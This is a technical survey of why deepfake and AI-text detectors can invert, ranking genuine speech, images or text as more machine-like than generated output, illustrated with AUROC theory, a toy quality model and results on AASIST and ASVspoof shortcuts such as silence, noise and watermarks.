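# Authenticity detectors that invert when AI output is better than human output

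## What authenticity detectors measure and how they can invert

An authenticity detector is a program that estimates whether a person or a machine made a recording, image or text. The model that produces the machine-made items is called the generator, and the items made by people are called genuine. Speech researchers call genuine recordings "bona fide" and detectors of synthetic or manipulated speech "spoof detectors". King (2025), in *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection*, describes synthetic speech as now natural enough to deceive listeners, so software is left to tell the two apart.

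Developers train most detectors on examples, and for a long time the machine-made examples were worse than the genuine ones. Synthetic voices buzzed, generated hands had too many fingers, and generated text drifted off topic. A detector trained on such material may learn to detect poor quality rather than machine origin, and its developers have little reason to notice while generators still produce poor work. When a generator's output is cleaner than human work usually is, such a detector will probably miss it. It may even invert, meaning that it ranks genuine items as more machine-like than machine-made ones.

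### From an item to a verdict

*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) defines a detector by a function D, which gives each text s a score, and a threshold γ. The detector labels the text "machine" if D(s) is at least γ and "human" otherwise. The same description fits detectors for speech and images.

A trained detector computes its score with a neural network that developers have fitted to items of known origin. A training-free detector uses a statistic chosen in advance, such as perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a reference language model. Whoever chooses the statistic must also assume whether high or low values indicate machine output, and this assumption is the score direction. A trained detector has a score direction too, but it comes from the training data and nobody writes it down.

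Two rates describe a detector's verdicts at a given threshold. The detection rate is the share of machine-made items that the detector flags as machine-made, and the false-alarm rate is the share of genuine items that it flags. A laxer threshold raises both. King considers it a basic difficulty of the field that every speech detector will label some genuine recordings as fake. The probability that a flagged item is machine-made depends on both rates and on how common machine-made items are among those tested.

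Since the rates move with the threshold, researchers usually report a figure that does without one: the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. The curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold slides from one end of the scale to the other. Hanley and McNeil, in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, gave the area a plain reading for medical tests: it is the chance that a randomly chosen diseased subject looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy one. For a detector, with ties counting half,

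AUROC = P(machine-made item scores higher) + ½ P(the two scores are equal).

A value of 1 means that every machine-made item scores above every genuine one, and guessing gives 0.5. Below 0.5 the detector is inverted, and at 0 it orders every pair backwards.

A detector can get a high AUROC by relying on a shortcut, a feature that correlates with the label in the training data but has nothing to do with who made the item. For example, if every genuine photograph in a training set is a compressed file and every generated image is uncompressed, a network can separate the two perfectly by file compression. Experimenters sometimes plant a shortcut on purpose to see whether a detector picks it up. Quality can also be a shortcut, and it is easier than compression to mistake for a real difference, because "machines do worse work" sounds like a general fact about machines even though it was only true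 of the machines of a certain year.

### How researchers measure quality

Researchers usually measure speech quality by asking listeners to rate each recording from 1 to 5 and averaging the ratings into a mean opinion score. Because listening tests are slow and expensive, researchers also train networks on past ratings to predict how listeners would rate new recordings. For images, they commonly use a preference score from a model trained on people's choices between pictures. Text has no single accepted scale. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) paid raters to score passages from 1 to 5 for grammar or text quality, and also used perplexity as an automatic measure.

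Output can score higher than the average person's work on any of these scales. A genuine recording may be made in a kitchen with a cheap microphone, and a genuine photograph may be badly lit. Developers also deliberately push generators above that average level. *A Difference-in-Difference Approach to Detecting AI-Generated Images* (Qi, Ye and colleagues, 2026) mentions ImageReward and Diffusion-DPO, two methods that use human feedback to tune image generators towards what people prefer, which may differ from what people produce.

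### A detector with one cue

A toy model captures the whole effect. Suppose the detector measures only quality and flags low-quality items. Mean quality is 4.0 for genuine items, 3.0 for items from an old generator, and 4.4 for items from a new one. Quality is normally distributed in each group, with a standard deviation of 0.5.

To get the AUROC, draw one genuine item and one machine-made item at random and subtract the second quality from the first. The difference is itself normal. Its mean is the human mean minus the generator mean, and its variance is the sum of the two variances. The detector orders the pair correctly whenever the difference is positive, so

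AUROC = Φ((human mean − generator mean) / √(0.5² + 0.5²)),

where Φ is the normal distribution function. For the old generator this is Φ(1.41), or about 0.92. For the new one it is Φ(−0.57), or about 0.29. If the developers set the threshold at 3.5, halfway between people and the old generator, the verdicts come out as follows.

| Who made the items | Mean quality | Share flagged at 3.5 | AUROC |
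|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.0 | 16% | – |
| Old generator | 3.0 | 84% | 0.92 |
| A generator level with people | 4.0 | 16% | 0.50 |
| New generator | 4.4 | 4% | 0.29 |

The detector measures quality perfectly in every row, and only the generator changes. In the last row, given equal numbers of genuine and machine-made items, a flag is four times as likely to fall on a genuine one. With equal spreads, the detector flags a larger share of people's items than of the new generator's at any threshold, so making the threshold stricter or laxer does not help.

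Testers can easily miss this inversion. If the test set contains equal amounts of output from the old and new generators, the AUROC is 0.60, the average of 0.92 and 0.29. The detector then looks weak overall, when it actually works on half of the generated material and inverts on the other half. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) avoids a related problem by scoring each generator separately against each of five collections of real images, because pooling the collections can hide a detector's sensitivity to one of them.

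### Chance, threshold and direction

People say a detector "stopped working" when any of three different things has happened, and only one of them is inversion.

The detector may have decayed to chance, with an AUROC near 0.5, because its cue no longer separates the groups. Qi and colleagues explain how this happens to detectors based on reconstruction error, which pass an image through a generative model and measure how much the result differs from the original. An image the model could have made comes back nearly unchanged, apart from some random noise. A photograph comes back with the same noise plus a gap, because it differs somewhat from anything the model produces. As generators improve, the gap shrinks until noise dominates both errors and the score carries no information. On this account the decay stops at 0.5 because the gap cannot become negative. The toy detector falls below 0.5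 because it relies on quality, and AI output can become better than human output. A detector can also work well on one generator and be near chance on others. In *RealStats* (2026), an image detector called RIGID has an AUROC of 0.978 on one version of the generator GLIDE, but 0.575 on ADM and 0.588 on DALL-E.

A misplaced threshold can look as bad as inversion but is far less serious. If a noisy phone line takes one point off every recording in the toy model, people average 3.0 and the old generator 2.0. The AUROC is still 0.92, but the detector, with its threshold at 3.5, now flags 84% of the people. *REALIS* (2026), a collection of images for testing detectors, shows thresholds misplaced in both directions. The detector LASTED reaches an AUROC of 0.81 on one part of the collection but catches only 12% of the generated images, because nearly all images, real or generated, score below its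 threshold. Another detector, EFFORT, flags between 52% and 59% of the real images. A few hundred labelled items would be enough to correct LASTED's threshold. Published accuracy figures can conceal the problem, though. *Micro-Defects Expose Macro-Fakes* (2026), for instance, openly reports accuracy at whichever threshold best separates the classes on the evaluation data, but users can't set a detector's threshold that way in practice.

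In a true inversion, the detector's ranking runs backwards. A programming error should be ruled out first, since a swapped label or a stray minus sign produces the same number. In *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026), the score at one setting reversed for two of seven image generators but kept its expected direction for the other five, whereas a sign error would have reversed it for all seven.

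AUROC and the flag rates at a fixed threshold usually agree about inversion, but they can disagree when human and AI scores have different spreads. If the new generator's scores have a standard deviation of 1.0, its output is often excellent but occasionally poor, and the AUROC is 0.36, which is clearly inverted. At the threshold of 3.5, however, the detector still flags more of the generator's items than people's (18% against 16%), because the poor ones fall in the low tail. An evaluation that reports only one of the two measures may therefore miss an inversion or overstate it.

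### Quality as a sign of the human, of the machine, or of neither

The toy detector treats high quality as evidence of human writing. Many people and some detectors do the opposite and treat polish as evidence of a machine. Sadasivan and colleagues treat low perplexity, which means high predictability, as a sign of quality when they check that paraphrasing has not made text worse. A common family of text detectors treats the same property as evidence of a machine.

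If the toy detector flags high quality instead of low, each AUROC becomes one minus its old value, which gives 0.08 for the old generator and 0.71 for the new one. This reversed detector inverts on low-quality machine output. The direction also determines whose work is falsely flagged. Flagging quality below 3.5 falsely flags the 16% of genuine items with the most hiss, blur or clumsy phrasing, while flagging quality above 4.5 falsely flags the best 16%.

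A detector that doesn't use quality at all, such as one that relies on traces a particular generator leaves in the pixels, can also fail or even invert. In *When Personalization Tricks Detectors*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested Fast-DetectGPT, a training-free text detector, on ordinary ChatGPT text and on imitations of famous novelists, including Austen and Dickens, by small language models trained on their books. The AUROC fell from 0.99 on the ordinary text to as low as 0.09 on the imitations. Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal to features that separate human from machine text in general writing but point the opposite way in personalised writing. This explanation doesn't require the imitations to be better than the originals.

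A low AUROC on a good generator is weak evidence that output quality is the cause. Better generators also tend to be newer, with different architectures and traces, and any of these differences could be responsible. A better test changes a recording's quality while keeping its source, human or machine, the same. If a detector treats high quality as a sign of human origin, it should score a degraded copy of a genuine recording as more likely to be synthetic, and a cleaned-up synthetic recording as less likely. Even then, the cleaning may leave traces of its own that affect the score.

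### Why inversion is not a limit on detection

A detector with an AUROC of 0.29 on a new generator has still found a real difference between AI and human text. It orders 71% of pairs wrongly, so reversing its score orders 71% of them correctly. *Bounding Neyman-Pearson Region with f-Divergences* (Mullhaupt and Peng, 2025) shows geometrically that the set of error rates tests can achieve is symmetric about its centre, so reversing any worse-than-chance test makes it better than chance. *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2026) accordingly puts the best achievable AUROC between 0.5 and 1 for any data. Individual detectors fall below 0.5 when someone fixes the score direction on one population and then applies it to another.

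What does limit detection is similarity. The standard measure is the total variation distance, TV, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. It is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they never overlap. Sadasivan and colleagues prove that for any detector

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

Chakraborty and colleagues give a short form of the proof. For any test, the false-alarm rate plus the share of machine-made items it misses is at least 1 − TV. The detection rate therefore exceeds the false-alarm rate by at most TV, and it cannot exceed 1. The bound is the area under the highest curve of detection rate against false-alarm rate that meets both conditions.

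Sadasivan and colleagues say they are the first to link this trade-off to AI-generated content, and that seems right, but a similar formula appeared earlier. Shapiro's *Bounds on the area under the ROC curve* (1999), published in an optics journal, derived upper and lower bounds on that area. *Lower Bounds on Information Requirements for Causal Network Inference* (2021) gives the upper bound as 1 − (1 − √(1 − ρ²))²/2, where ρ measures the overlap of the two distributions. If t is the square root, this expands to 1/2 + t − t²/2, which is the same expression with a different measure of distance.

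In the toy model, TV is 0.68 for the old generator, which allows an AUROC of at most 0.95, and a detector that uses only quality reaches 0.92. For a generator that matches people, TV is 0 and the maximum AUROC is 0.5. Aczel, Vettor and colleagues (2025), in *The Unwinnable Arms Race of AI Image Detection*, prove the equivalent result for accuracy: if the generator's distribution equals the real one, no detector does better than always guessing the more common class. The new generator exceeds people, so its output differs from theirs again, which raises TV to 0.31 and the maximum AUROC to 0.76. A detector retrained on this output, still with quality as the only cue, learns to flag high quality and reaches about 0.71.

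Sadasivan and colleagues follow their theorem with a forecast that detection will get harder as language models advance. They support it with estimates of total variation distance that shrink as models grow, both for small networks trained on synthetic data and across the four sizes of GPT-2. The GPT-2 estimates are coarse because they had to collapse the vocabulary into five classes to make the calculation feasible. The forecast is reasonable for these models, which were trained to imitate a body of text. Extending it to a generator that developers have tuned to write better than the text it learned from would need further argument.

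The upper bound on AUROC also applies to a detector with its scores reversed, so no detector's AUROC can fall below 1/2 − TV + TV²/2, which is 0.24 for the new generator. A severe inversion is therefore possible only where a good detector is also possible. More material from the same source widens the gap between the good detector and the inverted one. Chakraborty and colleagues show that TV between collections of independent samples approaches 1 as the collections grow, unless the underlying distributions are identical. In the toy model, averaging the quality of ten items from one source raises the retrained detector's AUROC from 0.71 to 0.96 and lowers the old detector's from 0.29 to 0.04.

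Retraining causes a problem when both generators remain in use, because the reversed detector scores 0.08 on the old one. A rule that flags values below 3.3 or above 4.7 keeps false alarms at 16%. It catches 73% of the old generator's items and 29% of the new one's, compared with 84% and 4% under the original rule.

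## Spoof detectors with a planted shortcut

The toy detector inverts because it has only one cue. A real spoof detector takes in a whole waveform or spectrum, and researchers can't tell from its weights which features it relies on. But they can test whether a given cue is strong enough to reverse the detector by planting the cue in one class of the training data and moving it to the other class at test time. Shim, González Hautamäki and colleagues (2023) did this systematically with then-current detectors in *How to Construct Perfect and Worse-than-Coin-Flip Spoofing Countermeasures*.

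They used the part of ASVspoof 2019, a standard public dataset, that covers synthesised and converted voices. The fake speech comes from six methods in the training set and thirteen in the test set. Like most speech researchers, they report the equal error rate instead of AUROC. This is the error rate at the threshold where the share of genuine clips the detector wrongly flags equals the share of synthetic clips it misses. Guessing gives 50%, and above 50% the detector flags a larger share of genuine clips than of synthetic ones.

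### Altering one class

Shim and colleagues chose five ordinary alterations: MP3 compression, added white noise, a change of loudness, replacing stretches of non-speech with digital zeros, and µ-law encoding, a coarse quantisation used in telephony. None of these is related to who or what produced the speech. In each biased configuration, they altered every clip of one class in training and every clip of one class at test. The table gives equal error rates for a Gaussian mixture model (GMM), an older statistical classifier, and a light version of AASIST, a neural network then among the best detectors.

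| Configuration | Altered in training | Altered at test | GMM, noise | AASIST, noise | AASIST, MP3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O | Nothing | Nothing | 7.92% | 1.39% | 1.39% |
| A | Genuine | Genuine | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.01% |
| B | Synthetic | Synthetic | 0.01% | 0.00% | 0.01% |
| C | Genuine | Synthetic | 99.98% | 99.98% | 94.00% |
| D | Synthetic | Genuine | 99.99% | 99.98% | 99.93% |

The detectors become almost perfect in A and B, where the cue points the same way in training and at test, but get almost everything wrong in C and D, where it points the other way at test. These figures imply a nearly complete inversion. If the equal error rate is e, the curve of detection rate against false-alarm rate passes through the point (e, 1 − e) and never falls, so the AUROC can't exceed 1 − e². With an equal error rate of 99.98%, the AUROC is at most 0.0004.

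Some alterations had much less effect. Changing the loudness left the GMM's error rate at 8% to 9% in C and D, and AASIST's at 21% and 24%. Zeroing the non-speech reversed the GMM (82% and 91%) but not AASIST (4% and 36%). A cue tied to the class can therefore reverse a detector if the detector picks it up and weights it more heavily than the real differences between the classes. The paper also lists a third detector, a light convolutional network, but its error rates match AASIST's in every row even though its regression coefficients differ. One column is probably a copying mistake, so it is safer to count only two detectors.

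The regression shows how the planted cue moves the scores of each class, which an error rate can't do. Shim and colleagues standardised the scores, with higher meaning more human, and fitted

s = µ + d·y + β₁Δ₁ + β₂Δ₂ + ε.

The label y is 1 for a genuine clip and 0 for a synthetic one. Δ₁ is 1 if the test clip's treatment differs from that of the genuine training clips, and 0 if it matches. Δ₂ is defined the same way for the synthetic training clips. The two coefficients are equal and opposite, with β₁ = −β\* and β₂ = β\*. In configuration A, a genuine test clip matches the genuine training clips and differs from the synthetic ones, so its score rises by β\*, while a synthetic clip's score falls by β\*. The gap between the class averages is therefore d in configuration O, d + 2β\* in A and B, and d − 2β\* in C and D. In C and D, synthetic clips score higher on average than genuine ones once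 2β\* exceeds d.

For the GMM with added noise, d is 0.12 and β\* is 0.53, so the gap is 1.19 standard deviations in A and B and −0.95 in C and D. With loudness, β\* is only 0.002 and the gap stays near 0.81. These coefficients are rough. Configuration O is part of every fit, so a well-fitting model would give the same d each time, but the GMM's d ranges from 0.12 to 0.81.

Three years later, the same group repeated the test in *Shortcut Learning in Binary Classifier Black Boxes* (Sahidullah, Shim and colleagues, 2026), using an AASIST model trained with random audio distortions, a common way to make detectors more robust. Noise still reversed the model's decisions, with error rates above 99.8% in C and D. MP3 compression now produced an error rate of only 36%, and µ-law encoding about 2%. Training on distorted audio evidently protects against only some planted cues.

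### Watermarks as an accidental plant

Nobody building a real detector would add noise to one class on purpose, but many developers of speech generators now do something similar by watermarking their output. The watermark is an inaudible signal that software can decode to identify the speech as synthetic. Chatterbox, an open generator from Resemble AI, adds a watermark called PerTh to every clip. Recordings of people normally carry no watermark, so a detector trained on both can learn that a watermark means "fake".

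Müller and Debus (2026), in *The Watermark Shortcut*, tested this by training one AASIST detector on the original ASVspoof 2019 clips and another on a copy whose only difference was that every synthetic clip carried the PerTh watermark. (Müller is also affiliated with Resemble AI.) They trimmed the silence from the start and end of each clip, for reasons explained below, and this trimming raises all the error rates. The table gives equal error rates averaged over three training runs.

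| Test clips carrying the watermark | Trained without watermarks | Trained with watermarked fakes |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic only | 10.7% | 0.7% |
| None | 13.8% | 31.2% |
| Genuine only | 16.4% | 74.6% |
| Both classes | 12.9% | 17.4% |

A developer who tested only on watermarked fakes would see an error rate of 0.7% and conclude that the detector was excellent. When only genuine speech carries the watermark, the detector inverts. Its error rate is 74.6%, which implies an AUROC of 0.44 or lower. At its fixed threshold, it flags 58% of the watermarked human recordings and only 20% of the unmarked fakes. The detector trained without watermarks flags 0.3% of the same human recordings, so the watermark doesn't simply make speech sound artificial. Two other networks trained in the same way had error rates of 80.3% and 67.0% when only genuine speech was watermarked.

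Müller and Debus then tested a commercial detector that they could query but not inspect. Adding the PerTh watermark to 100 genuine English clips raised its false-alarm rate from 4% to 13%. The vendor confirmed that its training data contained a lot of speech from generators that add PerTh by default. Three other watermarks produced false-alarm rates of 10%, 7% and 0%, though with 100 clips each, the smaller differences could be due to chance. The detector still caught nearly all synthetic clips with or without a watermark, so it didn't invert. It had apparently learned cues that do come from synthesis as well as the shortcut, so the shortcut only harmed people whose genuine recordings carried a watermark.

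To break the link between watermark and label, Müller and Debus retrained AASIST on the original clips plus a second copy in which every clip, genuine and synthetic, carried PerTh. The error rate on unmarked audio fell from 31.2% to 14.4%, close to the 13.8% of the detector trained without watermarks. Retraining also eliminated the loss of about nine points that the shortcut had caused on two outside collections. Adding the mark to genuine speech now changed the false-alarm rate by less than one point. This method works well for watermarks because software can add one to any recording. But developers have to know which cue to balance, and they discover most shortcuts late.

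### Silence

Silence is the best-documented shortcut that nobody planted. Developers of text-to-speech systems usually trim the silence from their training recordings, so the systems produce speech that starts and stops abruptly. Recordings of people in ASVspoof 2019 have longer silences at both ends. In *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden*, Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues (2021) gave a small neural network only the length of the silence before speech begins in each clip, and it reached an equal error rate of 15.1%. They also trained a stronger network on full recordings and removed the silence from only the test clips, which raised its error rate from 7% to 35%.

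A pause gives a detector two cues, its length and the faint room noise in it. The length depends on how someone edited the files. The noise comes from the microphone, and Müller and colleagues accept it as a legitimate cue because a synthesiser may fail to imitate it. In *The Impact of Silence on Speech Anti-Spoofing* (2023), detectors could still identify text-to-speech output after the experimenters had masked all the speech and left only the silence.

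Silence can also indicate either real or fake audio, depending on the dataset. In the replay part of ASVspoof 2019, where the fakes are recordings played back through a loudspeaker, *Ensemble Models for Spoofing Detection in Automatic Speaker Verification* (2019) reports more silence at the end of the fakes. *DeepFake Doctor* (2025) describes a video dataset, FakeAVCeleb, whose fake audio starts with silence. A detector that learned to measure silence on one dataset may therefore misclassify audio from another.

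In *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?*, Elabid and Arar (2026) trained a small classifier on each of the twelve layers of WavLM, a pretrained speech model, using ASVspoof 2019 with its silence left in. When they trimmed the silence from only the test clips, the equal error rate rose by between 6 and 20 percentage points, depending on the layer. They also tested on In-the-Wild, a collection of real and fake clips of public figures. At three of the layers, classifiers trained on trimmed audio made fewer errors on this collection than those trained with the silence left in, even when the test clips were untrimmed.

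Larger models and more data haven't removed the problem. Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026), in *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*, tested a detector built on XLS-R, a large pretrained speech model. Adding four seconds of digital silence to the start of synthetic clips raised its detection cost, a weighted sum of both kinds of error, about 65-fold from a very low 0.004. When the detector was trained on additional data from the newer ASVspoof 5, its detection cost still rose 17-fold, because that data has the same imbalance. Training with randomly trimmed silence, among other distortions, made the detector far less sensitive to the added silence, but raised its detection cost on unaltered audio to 0.203. The organisers of ASVspoof 5 trim the silence from their evaluation data, so a detector can no longer score well on it by measuring pauses.

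### Speaker identity

The evidence that detectors use the speaker's voice as a shortcut is weaker. *Speaker-Invariant Representation Learning for Spoofing Detection via Gradient Reversal* (2026) proposes that text-to-speech systems tend to produce a characteristic "model voice", which a detector can learn to recognise without learning anything general about synthesis.

Dar and Ross (2026), in *Probing Speaker Identity Sensitivity in Audio Deepfake Detectors*, tried to measure such reliance clip by clip. They converted the detector's output to log-odds and added a term proportional to the similarity between the clip's voice and another speaker's. They repeated this for ten speakers and used the spread of the resulting probabilities as the clip's identity sensitivity. The median sensitivity was 29 times higher for clips that AASIST misclassified than for clips it classified correctly. For another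 network, RawNet2, it was 52 times higher for misclassified clips.

Those ratios overstate the case for speaker identity. The calculation never changes the audio or reruns the detector. Also, a given shift in log-odds changes a probability most when that probability is near 0.5, where errors are common anyway. The distance of AASIST's output from 0.5 alone predicts its errors with an AUROC of 0.936, compared with 0.954 for the new score.

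Dar and Ross therefore ran a second test that did change the audio, using voice-conversion software to give genuine clips another person's voice. AASIST's output moved by 0.107 on average for the 250 clips with the highest sensitivity and by 0.006 for the 250 with the lowest. This is better evidence, but voice conversion also makes a clip synthetic, so the score should change even if the detector ignores identity. The sensitive clips probably also started nearer the threshold, where any disturbance has more effect. Dar and Ross report no inversion, and they describe the results as consistent with reliance on identity, not as proof of it.

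### Evidence on quality as a cue

None of these experiments shows that detectors in use treat high quality as a sign of a human speaker. Noise and MP3 compression lower quality, but Shim and colleagues deliberately tied them to a class. The evidence is mixed on whether detectors learn such a link from ordinary training data.

The main evidence in favour comes from Shim, Sahidullah and colleagues' *Beyond Silence* (2024). They trained AASIST on unaltered data and added noise only to the test clips of one class. Noise on genuine clips raised the error rate from 0.83% to 31.08%, while noise on synthetic clips lowered it to 0.39%. They conclude that detectors tend to associate degraded audio with fakes. Unfamiliarity could explain part of this, since changing the loudness of genuine clips also raised the error rate, to 5.33%. The pattern held for a lighter AASIST when they removed silence from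 both the training and test data. When they removed it from the training data only, the pattern reversed, and noise made genuine clips easier to classify.

Another result from the same paper is harder to attribute to unfamiliar test audio. A detector trained with noise added only to the genuine clips had a 71% error rate on unaltered speech, which is an inversion. This would happen if the detector had learned to treat noise as a sign of human speech and the synthetic test clips already registered as slightly noisier than the genuine ones. Noise level would then be a natural cue in this dataset, although the paper doesn't test this explanation directly.

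Other measurements suggest that quality matters little in these datasets. Rubio and colleagues compared eleven acoustic properties of genuine and synthetic clips in three ASVspoof editions, and measures of signal quality barely separated the two classes in any of them. Sahidullah and colleagues applied their regression to unaltered ASVspoof 2019 data and found that the proportion of non-speech in a clip influenced AASIST's scores far more than the clip's estimated noise level did.

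## A standard speech detector against modern voice clones

Most of the synthetic speech in the previous section came from generators of 2019 or earlier. Current voice-cloning systems sound much better, so they can test whether a detector can invert without a planted cue. Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Beyond the Benchmark*, using the developers' unmodified release of AASIST. In several conditions, AASIST flagged more genuine recordings than clones.

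### The detector and the clones

AASIST works on the raw waveform. Its first stage, taken from an earlier network called RawNet2, passes the sound through learned frequency filters and then through layers that extract features. The second stage arranges these features into two graphs, one for frequency and one for time, and learns which connections within and between them matter. The network outputs one score for "spoof" and one for "bona fide", and the higher score decides the label. According to King, developers now build AASIST into larger systems. The released version has only 0.3 million parameters. It was trained on ASVspoof 2019, where its equal error rate is around 1%.

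Baroudi and colleagues took genuine English speech from four collections: audiobooks, meetings recorded with distant microphones, acted emotional dialogue, and air-traffic radio. For each genuine clip, a cloning system read the same words in a voice copied from a different clip, so it couldn't imitate the original delivery. They tested four open systems. One of them, Alibaba's Qwen3-TTS, was tested in two modes, copying a voice either from a recording plus its transcript ("transcript mode") or from a numerical summary of the voice alone ("embedding mode"). Each cell in the table covers 100 pairs and gives the percentage of clones that AASIST flagged, followed by the percentage of matching genuine clips it flagged.

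| Genuine speech | Qwen3-TTS, transcript | Qwen3-TTS, embedding | Chatterbox | XTTS-v2 | F5-TTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks | 39 / 19 | 6 / 19 | 16 / 19 | 86 / 19 | 20 / 19 |
| Meetings | 13 / 17 | 1 / 17 | 24 / 19 | 89 / 17 | 36 / 14 |
| Acted emotion | 10 / 14 | 8 / 14 | 12 / 14 | 91 / 14 | 11 / 14 |
| Air-traffic radio | 92 / 99 | 87 / 99 | 95 / 99 | 91 / 99 | 75 / 99 |

AASIST detects Qwen3-TTS in only one of eight cells, transcript mode on audiobooks. In the other seven, it flags genuine clips more often than clones. With 100 clips per cell, the gaps of four to six points for acted emotion and for transcript mode on meetings could easily be chance, so those results are best read as no discrimination. In embedding mode, AASIST flags 1% of clones and 17% of genuine clips on meetings, and 6% and 19% on audiobooks, and these gaps are too large to dismiss as chance. XTTS-v2 is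 the only system that AASIST catches reliably, except on radio, where it flags 91% of clones but also 99% of genuine transmissions.

### What a single threshold can establish

Baroudi and colleagues conclude that AASIST is unusable on air-traffic radio "at any threshold". Their figures don't establish this, because they report flag rates at one threshold and no AUROC. If a detector has false-alarm rate f and detection rate d at some threshold, all that follows is

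d(1 − f) ≤ AUROC ≤ 1 − f(1 − d).

For XTTS-v2 on radio, this gives a possible AUROC range of 0.01 to 0.91. Almost every clip falls on the "spoof" side of the threshold, so the rates give very little information about how the detector ranks clips further up the scale. A stricter threshold might or might not separate the two groups well. Even the result of 1% against 17% for embedding-mode clones of meeting speech is compatible with an AUROC as high as 0.83.

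Such extreme cases would need oddly shaped score distributions. If both groups' scores are normal with equal spread, as in the toy model, the meeting result corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.17 and the radio results to values between 0.1 and 0.3. True inversion is therefore likely, but it can't be confirmed until the scores are published.

A second benchmark, *VoxENES 2026* (Sharma and Wang, 2026), tested eight detectors on English and Spanish speech from ten recent systems, including Qwen3-TTS and Chatterbox. It reports equal error rates, which don't depend on the released threshold. AASIST2, which is related to AASIST and was also trained on ASVspoof 2019, had an equal error rate of 54.4% on the unprocessed clips and 57.9% when clips with added noise, compression and other alterations were included. Both rates are above 50%, so AASIST2 did rank real and synthetic speech in the wrong order,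 though only mildly. Under the same normal assumption, 54.4% corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.44. The best detector, a spectrogram model trained on the newer ASVspoof 5, had an overall error rate of 29%.

### Does quality explain the reversal?

The radio results are the best evidence for a quality explanation. The genuine speech in ASVspoof 2019 is studio-clean, whereas air-traffic radio is noisy, clipped and limited to a narrow band of frequencies. A detector that treats poor sound as a sign of synthesis would flag nearly all genuine radio speech. It would also flag clones of radio voices, though less often, if they pick up some of the radio sound from the recordings they copy. The results match this pattern, and the share of embedding-mode clones flagged rose from at most 8% on the other three collections to 87% on radio, although the generator was the same.

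The listeners' comments also suggest that a clone can be cleaner than a genuine recording of this kind. Baroudi and colleagues asked three people to pick the genuine clip from pairs that each contained a meeting recording and a clone, and later to explain how they decided. All three mentioned background and channel sounds, such as other speakers or the beeps around radio transmissions, which only the genuine clips contained. Two mentioned breathing and microphone noise. King cites a 2015 detector that tested for the small pop of breath hitting a microphone.

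Other parts of the table fit this explanation badly. If AASIST treated noise as a sign of synthesis, distant-microphone meetings should cause more false alarms than audiobooks, but the rates are similar, at 14% to 19% for meetings and 19% for audiobooks. The F5-TTS results fit even worse. Its audiobook clones scored 25 out of 100 on a combined measure of intelligibility and sound quality, while the other systems scored between 58 and 67. A detector of bad audio should have caught the F5-TTS clones, but AASIST flagged only 20% of them, against 19% of the genuine clips.

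AASIST failed on clones that people could still usually identify. Listeners who can't tell a clone from a recording should pick the clone as the real one half the time. Actual listeners picked Qwen3-TTS in 36% of rounds in embedding mode and 27% in transcript mode, and the other systems in 9% or fewer. This rules out the simplest version of the claim, that inversion begins when machine speech becomes more convincing than human speech. Cleanliness could still explain the inversion, because the missing background noise that made a clone unconvincing to listeners may have led AASIST to classify it as genuine.

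On the meeting recordings, where Baroudi and colleagues have human judgements, AASIST and listeners rank the systems by detectability in nearly the same order. Only XTTS-v2 and F5-TTS swap places, and listeners accepted those two in just 6% and 1% of rounds. This weakens the paper's further argument against quality as the explanation, which is that the two orders don't match. The detection rates are stronger evidence than the order. AASIST caught 89% of the XTTS-v2 clones and 36% of the F5-TTS clones, so it has probably learned to recognise some trace that XTTS-v2 leaves. On audiobooks, an AI judge accepted XTTS-v2 more often than any other system, while AASIST still caught 86% of its clones, but that judge changed its answer on 43% of those pairs when the clips were played in the opposite order.

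Silence could also contribute, because it strongly affects detectors trained on ASVspoof 2019. Baroudi and colleagues padded clips shorter than about four seconds with digital zeros, and radio transmissions average only 12 words. But the acted dialogue averages 11 words and AASIST flagged only 14% of it, so padding alone can't explain the radio result.

Sharma and Wang tested the quality explanation more directly by adding white noise to only the synthetic clips. If detectors treat noise as a sign of synthesis, their error rates should fall.

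| Synthetic clips | AASIST2 error rate | RawNet2 error rate |
|---|---|---|
| No added noise | 54.4% | 51.3% |
| Light noise (20 dB) | 59.0% | 40.0% |
| Heavy noise (10 dB) | 67.5% | 27.9% |

RawNet2 behaves as the quality explanation predicts, but AASIST2 does the opposite, and noisier fakes pass as human more easily. Shim, Sahidullah and colleagues had found that noise made fakes slightly easier for the original AASIST to catch. Evidently, noise can affect even closely related detectors in opposite ways.

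### Changing the generator

In *Benchmarking Fake Voice Detection in the Fake Voice Generation Arms Race*, Mao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested eight detectors trained on ASVspoof 2019 against each voice generator separately. The genuine speech always came from clean audiobook recordings. They also scored each generator with DNSMOS, a network that predicts how listeners would rate a clip. The table shows AASIST's results for the text-to-speech systems.

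| Source | Predicted quality | AASIST error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine recordings | 3.34 | – |
| Matcha-TTS | 3.31 | 41.7% |
| YourTTS | 3.29 | 42.7% |
| FireRedTTS-1S | 3.27 | 57.9% |
| MaskGCT | 3.27 | 56.9% |
| FastSpeech2 | 3.11 | 14.2% |
| Grad-TTS | 2.90 | 37.7% |

AASIST inverts on FireRedTTS-1S and MaskGCT, although neither has higher predicted quality than the genuine recordings, or the highest among the generators. Both use a language model to predict a sequence of sound tokens and a neural audio codec to turn the tokens into a waveform. Mao and colleagues suggest that this last step removes the artefacts that detectors rely on. At the bottom of the table, Grad-TTS sounds worse than FastSpeech2 but is much harder to detect.

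Better generators still tend to be harder to detect. Mao and colleagues also report predicted quality and AASIST's error rate for nine vocoders, the programs that turn a spectrogram into sound. Across all 15 generators, the correlation between the two is about 0.46, so quality accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in error rate.

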